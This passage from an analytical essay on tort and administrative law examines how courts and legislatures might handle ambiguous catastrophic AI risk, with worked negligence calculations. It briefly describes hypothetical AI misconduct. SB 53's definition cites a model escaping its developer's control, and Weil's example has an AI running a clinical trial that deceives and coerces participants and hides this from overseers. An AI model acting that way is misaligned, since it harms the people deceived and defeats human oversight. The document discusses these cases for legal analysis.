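The Fukushima judges all gave reasons for trusting or distrusting the assessment. In *Rationally Arbitrary Decisions in Administrative Law* (2015), the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule argues that officials sometimes have no such reason to give, and that judges should not demand one.

American courts can strike down an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious," which usually means that the agency has not given a good reason for it. Vermeule distinguishes a reason for choosing one option over another from a reason for choosing something rather than nothing. Suppose an agency must set a limit on a chemical by June, and the evidence supports any limit between 5 and 10 units equally well. The agency has no reason to prefer 6 to 8, but it has a good reason to pick a number, because otherwise there will be no limit. Picking 6 is then arbitrary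 but rational, and so is tossing a coin. Vermeule concludes that courts should let such decisions stand.

An agency could abuse this argument by not looking for evidence. Vermeule therefore accepts that courts should check whether the agency has made a reasonable effort to learn more. But when nobody knows whether more research would help, he would also have courts defer to the agency's decision to stop looking.

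Weisbach summarizes two of Vermeule's examples. The Fish and Wildlife Service had to decide whether the flat-tailed horned lizard was threatened, but the only way to estimate its numbers, counting droppings, had been discredited. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to judge the safety of storing waste that stays radioactive for hundreds of thousands of years, much longer than it could model.

Courts have upheld one agency's assumption about an unquantified risk and rejected another's. In 1983 the Supreme Court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tell its licensing boards to assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would release nothing into the environment. In 2009 the Ninth Circuit ruled against the government on the flat-tailed horned lizard because it had treated a lack of evidence that the population was falling as evidence that the lizard was surviving. The lizard ruling is easier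 to defend logically. Vermeule could reply that the government still had to decide whether to list the lizard, and that the court's criticism did not show which choice was right.

Vermeule's argument is compatible with every position on ambiguity, since an agency with no reason to prefer one could adopt any of them. It is the best argument for letting a legislature or agency announce a value of α, even though nobody can show that 0.6 is better than 0.65.

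The argument is weaker when one of the possible errors is catastrophic. A defender of maximin would say that the severity of the worst case still gives the agency a reason for its choice. The argument also applies poorly to juries. Tossing a coin to decide whether a defendant was careless would be unfair to whoever lost, and jurors who cannot decide can already apply the burden of proof.

### Federal guidance

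Circular A-4 is the Office of Management and Budget's guidance to federal agencies on how to analyze the rules they propose. The 2003 version briefly covers uncertainty that nobody can quantify. In the passage Farber quotes, it suggests that an agency facing such uncertainty might present several plausible scenarios, along with any information that helps show which is most likely. If the uncertainty significantly affects the conclusion about net benefits, the agency should consider doing more research before it makes the rule.

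Farber objects that this doesn't explain how to construct the scenarios or what to do with them. If a rule would save thousands of lives in one scenario and none in another, the agency would still have to choose, and it could follow the worst case, an average or its own preference. The 2003 version also recommends break-even analysis when an agency cannot quantify important benefits, but that would rarely settle a case like this.

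The advice to do more research is sensible for arsenic but less so for a danger that may arrive before the results. The public also remains exposed during the delay, a drawback the circular leaves to the agency's judgment.

The Biden administration replaced the circular on November 9, 2023. The new version lowered the discount rate for future benefits to 2%, which gave more weight to preventing distant disasters, and it gave agencies more room to account for people's aversion to risk. On January 31, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, which directed the budget office to revoke the 2023 version and reinstate the one from 2003. Agencies therefore again present scenarios without a rule for choosing among them. Farber's proposals for better guidance, including benchmark values of α, have not been adopted.

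### How the AI statutes define catastrophic risk

The first American state laws on catastrophic risk from AI set a number for the size of the loss but none for its probability. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must come from a single incident and either kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of the following:

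- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or acted in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

The definition does not specify how likely a disaster must be to count as "foreseeable and material." The phrase excludes pure speculation, as the Ninth Circuit's credibility test did for the collider. But a developer who believed the skeptics of 2023 could interpret it very differently from one who believed the concerned group.

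The law reduces this problem by requiring disclosure instead of a particular level of safety. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risks, what thresholds it uses and how it reduces the risks it finds. In effect, each developer chooses its own way of handling ambiguity and then has to follow it, much as Stanley suggests for officials. A developer that is optimistic about the risks can therefore write a framework that reflects that optimism.

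The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of killing or seriously injuring at least 100 people or doing at least $1 billion in damage. "Unreasonable" is a term from negligence law, and a court would have had to weigh the danger against the burden of avoiding it without a number for the danger. Amendments in 2026 removed that prohibition and brought the definition of catastrophic risk into line with California's. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

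Neither law requires a best estimate of the risk, and neither adopts maximin, since a developer may release a model that carries a catastrophic risk if it has followed its framework and made the required disclosures. The laws could still matter in a negligence case, because a plaintiff could compare what the developer did with what it committed to do in its framework. Jurors could make that comparison without choosing between risk estimates of 0.12% and 20%.

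### The suit to halt frontier development

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced AI models. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity, according to a November 2026 Claims Journal report.

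The request is close to maximin, because it would give up the benefits of further development to remove the worst case. It also resembles the attempt to stop the collider, but the nonprofits have two advantages over Sancho and Wagner. The companies that control the technology are defendants, whereas CERN never properly became one. CERN's experts had also called the collider safe, while some of the AI companies' leaders have said publicly that their products might be catastrophic. That makes it harder for the companies to dismiss the fear as speculative, though an executive's warning is still a personal judgment of the kind that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust.

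The nonprofits may have trouble getting a judge to consider the danger at all. Since 2004, a private party suing under California's unfair competition law has had to show that it lost money or property because of the practice it complains about, and a disaster that has not happened has not caused such a loss. If they pass that test, *Reserve Mining* suggests that a judge might prefer a less drastic remedy. The Eighth Circuit could order one because people already knew how to keep mining waste out of a lake. A judge who wanted to let AI development continue with better safeguards would need evidence about which safeguards work.

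## One AI breach question decided under each rule

Suppose a developer released an AI model without a precaution that would have cost $2 billion. The court has good evidence about the precaution, and both sides agree that it would have removed the risk of a particular disaster and that the disaster would cost $10 trillion. They dispute only the probability of the disaster, which three credible experts put at 0.0001%, 0.01% and 1%.

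Because the precaution would have removed the whole risk, P equals the chance of the disaster. The break-even probability is $2 billion divided by $10 trillion, or 0.02%, so two of the experts' estimates are below it and one is above. All three estimates are far lower than the 10% that most kinds of AI risk exceeded in the study by Saeri and colleagues, but they concern a single model and a much larger loss.

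### The verdicts

The table shows the expected loss the court would use under each rule. Omitting the precaution is a breach if that figure exceeds $2 billion.

| Rule | Expected loss | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Danger unproved | $0 | No breach |
| Lowest estimate | $10 million | No breach |
| Median | $1 billion | No breach |
| Geometric mean | $1 billion | No breach |
| Arithmetic mean | $33.7 billion | Breach |
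| Smooth model | $57.7 billion | Breach |
| Maxmin expected utility | $100 billion | Breach |

Under the smooth model, the court gives the experts equal weight, squares the expected loss each implies, averages the squares and takes the square root. Squaring makes the largest expected loss count for more, which is how this version of the model represents ambiguity aversion.

Under α-maxmin, the figure is α × $100 billion + (1 − α) × $10 million. It exceeds $2 billion when α is above about 0.02, so even a very optimistic court would find a breach. Minimax regret gives the same result, because the maximum regret is $98 billion for omitting the precaution and about $2 billion for taking it.

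Switching from the geometric mean to the arithmetic mean raises the expected loss about 34-fold, while switching from the arithmetic mean to the worst case raises it only threefold. In this case, the choice of how to calculate a single best estimate affects the result more than the choice between the arithmetic mean and the worst case.

This is partly because there are only three experts. If ninety-nine experts had said 0.0001% and one had said 1%, the arithmetic mean would give an expected loss of about $1 billion, and therefore no breach, while maxmin expected utility would still give $100 billion.

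A more expensive precaution would also make attitudes to ambiguity matter more. If it cost between $1 billion and $33.7 billion, the verdict would depend on how the court averaged the estimates. Between $33.7 billion and $100 billion, the developer would win under the arithmetic mean and the plaintiff would win under maxmin expected utility. Under the smooth model, the plaintiff would win below $57.7 billion and the developer above it. A precaution that expensive would probably mean delaying the AI model's release for a long time or not releasing it at all.

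Courts might not count that as a precaution. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil explains why in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. When a driver hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk. Weil expects courts to be just as unwilling to ask whether a developer should have built its system.

Ramakrishnan disagrees. People accept that others will drive for trivial reasons, but no similar custom lets a company release a dangerous model on the grounds that nobody could have predicted or prevented its behavior. Courts have also said that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. If Ramakrishnan is right, a plaintiff could argue that the developer should not have released the model. B would then include everything the developer and the public would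 have lost without the release, and could easily fall in the range where the outcome depends on attitudes to ambiguity.

### A fourth expert

Suppose one of the parties calls a fourth expert, who agrees with either the lowest or the highest of the original estimates.

| Rule | Fourth expert says 0.0001% | Original three experts | Fourth expert says 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | $505 million | $1 billion | $50.5 billion |
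| Geometric mean | $316 million | $1 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Arithmetic mean | $25.3 billion | $33.7 billion | $50.3 billion |
| Smooth model | $50.0 billion | $57.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| Maxmin expected utility | $100 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion |

Adding another low estimate changes none of the verdicts, but adding another high one leads to a finding of breach under both the median and the geometric mean. The median rises because the two middle estimates would then be 0.01% and 1%, and the median is halfway between them. A single extreme estimate usually has little effect on the median.

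To overturn the other verdicts, a defendant would need many more witnesses. It would take 48 more experts estimating 0.0001% to bring the arithmetic mean below the break-even probability, and about 2,500 to bring the smooth model's figure below $2 billion. Under maxmin expected utility, no number would be enough. A judge could reduce the incentive to collect witnesses by counting only one estimate for each group of experts who rely on the same evidence.

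### Extinction

Now suppose the disaster would kill everyone. US regulators value a life at about $10 million, according to Weil's interviewer, so eight billion deaths would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. The break-even probability for the $2 billion precaution falls to one in 40 million. Even the least worried expert's estimate, one in a million, gives an expected loss of $80 billion. Omitting the precaution is therefore a breach under every rule that uses the experts' estimates, and only a court that found the danger unproved would still excuse the developer.

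On the least worried expert's estimate, there is a breach if a life is worth more than $250,000. Weil says courts tend to award less for a death than the value regulators place on a life, largely because the awards leave out what the life was worth to the person who lost it. Posner's figure of $600 trillion for human extinction comes to only $75,000 a life. At that value, the same expert's estimate gives an expected loss of $600 million, which is too low for a breach.

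The rules agree about extinction only because the loss is so large, and the same arithmetic would justify much more expensive precautions. A developer would have to spend up to $80 billion to remove the risk under the lowest estimate, and up to $800 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year, under the highest. Phillips-Robins calls this problem fanaticism, and every rule that uses the estimates has it.

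### A precaution that might backfire

In the original case, the precaution could only help. Suppose instead that the chance of the $10 trillion disaster is 2% without the precaution. One credible model predicts that the precaution would cut this chance to 1%, and another credible model predicts that it would raise it to 3%.

Keeping a model's weights private might be a precaution of this kind. Ramakrishnan suggests that once many AI models can carry out cyberattacks, publishing another model's weights might help defenders more than attackers, but nobody yet knows which side would gain more.

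Without the precaution, the expected loss is $200 billion on either model. With it, the expected cost, including the $2 billion price, is $102 billion if the first model is right and $302 billion if the second is. Under maxmin expected utility, omitting the precaution is now the better choice, because the worst case is $200 billion without it and $302 billion with it. A court that gave the models equal weight would also find no breach, but only narrowly, because the average cost with the precaution is $202 billion. Under α-maxmin, there is a breach only if α is below 0.49. An optimistic court would therefore require this precaution and a pessimistic one would not, which is the reverse of the original case.

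Looking only at the worst case can also rule out a precaution that seems well worth taking. If the second model predicted a rise to only 2.1%, the expected cost with the precaution would be $102 billion or $212 billion, an average of $157 billion. That is $43 billion less than omitting it would cost, but maxmin expected utility would still favor omitting it.

### A loss too large to pay

In practice, the threat of a $10 trillion judgment might not change what the developer does, because no developer could pay it. If a developer is worth $100 billion and accepts the most worried expert's 1% estimate of the risk, its expected liability is only $1 billion, half the price of the precaution. It saves money by omitting the precaution, even though this would be a breach under most of the rules that account for ambiguity. At a 1% risk, a developer would have to be worth more than $200 billion before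 the threat of liability gave it a financial reason to comply.

This is one reason van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, would probably choose regulation over lawsuits if they could have only one. They add that judges sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms because they think unlimited liability would be unfair or bad for society.

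Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives developers with limited assets better incentives than strict liability does. This holds only if reasonable care costs less than the developer expects to lose by being careless. The argument doesn't apply here because the $2 billion precaution costs more than a developer worth $100 billion would expect to lose without it.

Legislatures could also remove the question of breach from these cases. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarizes a model bill that would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Catastrophic harm means at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The institute argues that victims can't prove negligence when only a few companies have access to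 the evidence about design and safety choices.

Under such a law, a court would not have to choose among the figures in the first table. But the developer would still have to estimate the danger when deciding how careful to be, and a developer worth $100 billion would still save money by omitting the precaution.

### Damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) proposed making developers pay for uninsurable risks before a catastrophe happens. If an AI system caused a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe, the court would award punitive damages based on the expected loss from that catastrophe, on top of compensation for the actual harm.

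Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, describes an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from the humans in charge. The drug harms 100 participants, costing each $100,000. The jury finds that deploying the system also created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. That is an expected loss of $2 billion, which is divided among the 100 participants, so each receives $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

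Weil would award higher damages when the steps that could have prevented the actual harm would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. The line between insurable and uninsurable losses is unsettled. Weil says current policies cover up to about $10 billion. Weil would start with a low limit and let a developer raise it by showing that it can buy more coverage.

If a near miss exposed the danger in the hypothetical case, the same three experts could testify about punitive damages. A jury needs to know only whether P is above 0.02% to decide breach, but it needs a specific value for P to set these damages. The award could be $10 million on the lowest estimate, $1 billion on the median, $33.7 billion on the arithmetic mean or $100 billion on the highest.

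Weil replies that any policy to reduce AI risk depends at least implicitly on an estimate of how large that risk is, and that a jury will know more than a regulator because it will have seen how the system failed. The jury's knowledge is a real advantage. But a regulator deciding whether to require the $2 billion precaution would not need an exact estimate of the risk, for the same reason that a court deciding breach would not.

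Weil also thinks juries can be inaccurate as long as they aren't biased, because developers respond to the damages they expect on average. If each jury believed one of the three experts at random, the average award would be $33.7 billion, the same as under the arithmetic mean. But a developer worth $50 billion could pay only half of a $100 billion award, so its average payment would be about $17 billion. Random errors therefore weaken the incentive when the largest awards exceed what the developer can pay.

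An average payment of $17 billion still justifies the $2 billion precaution if a near miss is certain to happen first. If the chance of a near miss is one in ten, the expected payment is $1.7 billion, and the developer saves money by omitting the precaution. Weil accepts that the proposal works badly when near misses are unlikely. It could also lead companies to fix the failures that produce lawsuits without fixing the ones that could produce a catastrophe. Weil sees no strong reason to expect either problem, but there is little evidence against them.

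American courts usually require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and they are reluctant to set those damages at many times the compensation. In the clinical trial example, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. Weil doubts courts will change these rules on their own and hopes legislatures will. A few cases might meet the existing test, since Ramakrishnan thinks a developer would invite punitive damages if it defended releasing a dangerous model by saying it had been unable to reduce the risk.

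Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous models. Insurers have more reason to be cautious than an optimistic developer does, so in the hypothetical case, a developer that believed the lowest estimate might have to pay a premium based on a higher one. But some insurers are already trying to exclude AI risks. If no insurer would sell enough coverage, the requirement would amount to a ban for any developer without the capital to insure itself.

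### Judging after the event

A jury also knows how things turned out, which the developer did not. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested the effect of this knowledge by asking people whether a city should take a precaution against flooding. Temple Law's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* describes the precaution as hiring people to tend a bridge over the winter. Among participants who decided before any accident, 24% said the city should take it, compared with 56.9% of those who judged the city as jurors after an accident. The jurors also gave significantly higher estimates of the chance of a flood.

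Part of this difference could be reasonable, because a disaster is evidence of how likely it was. Suppose the court in the hypothetical case first considers the three experts equally likely to be right, and then the disaster happens. The expert who said 1% had put its probability at 100 times the next expert's figure and 10,000 times the third's. The court should now be 99% confident that that expert was right. Its best estimate of the original danger rises from 0.34% to 0.99%, so the arithmetic mean now gives almost the same result as the worst case.

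But breach depends on what a reasonable developer would have believed before the disaster. If the evidence at the time of release supported an estimate of only 0.01%, omitting the precaution was not a breach, even if the disaster has since shown that the most worried expert was probably right that the danger was close to 1%.

An outcome can sometimes show what a developer should have known, for example if an ordinary test would have revealed the way the model failed. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, discusses outcomes as possible evidence of how likely they were beforehand and of how good a decision was, and finds that courts handle them inconsistently. Weil draws a similar distinction for near misses. The way a system failed can help show what its developer knew or should have known, but jurors should remember that the developer did not know it would fail in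 that way.

Estimates the developer recorded before the release would help, because nobody could have made them in hindsight. *Operational Agency* (2026) suggests that an AI system's own internal risk assessments could supply P and L for the Hand formula, and that plaintiffs could obtain them as evidence. This might work for harms the system has often encountered. For a disaster that has never happened, the system's estimate would have no better basis than the experts', and the court would have to decide how much weight to give it, as it would with a fourth expert's estimate.

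### Comparing one person at a time

The calculations so far compare everyone's combined losses with the full cost of the precaution. Atiq (2026), in *The Disaggregated Hand Formula*, argues that courts should first compare individuals, starting with the person who would bear the largest share of the precaution's cost and the person who faces the largest expected loss. If one has much more at stake, that person's interest prevails. If their stakes are roughly equal, the court compares the next pair. If no pair produces a clear winner, the court uses the ordinary formula.

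In one of Atiq's examples, a company could spend $1,001 to prevent a 10% risk of a $10,000 loss to a town's only resident. The expected loss is $1,000, so the company is not in breach under the ordinary formula if it doesn't spend the money. But the cost would be split among 100 shareholders at about $10 each, and any of them would gladly pay $10 to avoid an expected loss of $1,000 to themselves. Atiq thinks that if they refuse to pay it to protect the resident, they treat the resident's interests as less important than their own.

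Atiq uses the same reasoning to explain why a jury found against Ford over the Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could explode in a rear-end collision. Ford had calculated that a safer design would cost the industry $137 million and prevent only $49.5 million in harm. But the design would have cost $11 per car, and Atiq estimates that the expected harm to a buyer was at least $17.50 if a life is valued at $1 million. At the $200,000 regulators then used, the average buyer's expected harm was only about $4, although buyers who drove more would have faced a greater risk.

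Suppose the $10 trillion disaster means a million deaths, valued at $10 million each, in a city of ten million people who all face the same risk. The 100 million shareholders, many of them invested through pension funds, would each pay $20 toward the $2 billion cost of the precaution. The table shows each resident's expected loss.

| Estimate of the danger | Resident's expected loss | Shareholder's cost |
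|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | $1 | $20 |
| 0.01% | $100 | $20 |
| 0.34% (arithmetic mean) | $3,367 | $20 |
| 1% | $10,000 | $20 |

Using the middle expert's estimate, there is no breach under the ordinary formula, but the resident has five times as much at stake as the shareholder. Whether this changes the verdict depends on how large a gap the court is willing to ignore, which Atiq leaves open. A court that treated $100 and $20 as roughly equal would return to the ordinary formula and find for the developer.

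The method helps victims less when the danger is spread over more people. If the same million deaths could happen anywhere in the world, each person's expected loss would be only $12.50 even on the highest estimate, less than a shareholder's $20. A company with a few large owners would also fare better than a widely held one. A founder who owned a tenth of the developer would bear $200 million of the precaution's cost, far more than any resident's expected loss. Everyone in Atiq's examples starts with the same income, and a court that took the founder's wealth into account might give this burden less weight. Without that adjustment, a company could avoid liability by having a few rich owners.

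Atiq adds that courts applying the method should allow for people's strong aversion to extreme risks, which would increase the weight of the residents' losses. Courts would then again have to decide how much extra weight to give those losses.

A court that took the Kantian view and ignored the shareholders' costs would still have to decide whether the risk to each city resident was significant. The answer would depend on which expert's estimate the court accepted, because the estimates of each resident's chance of dying in the disaster range from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000.
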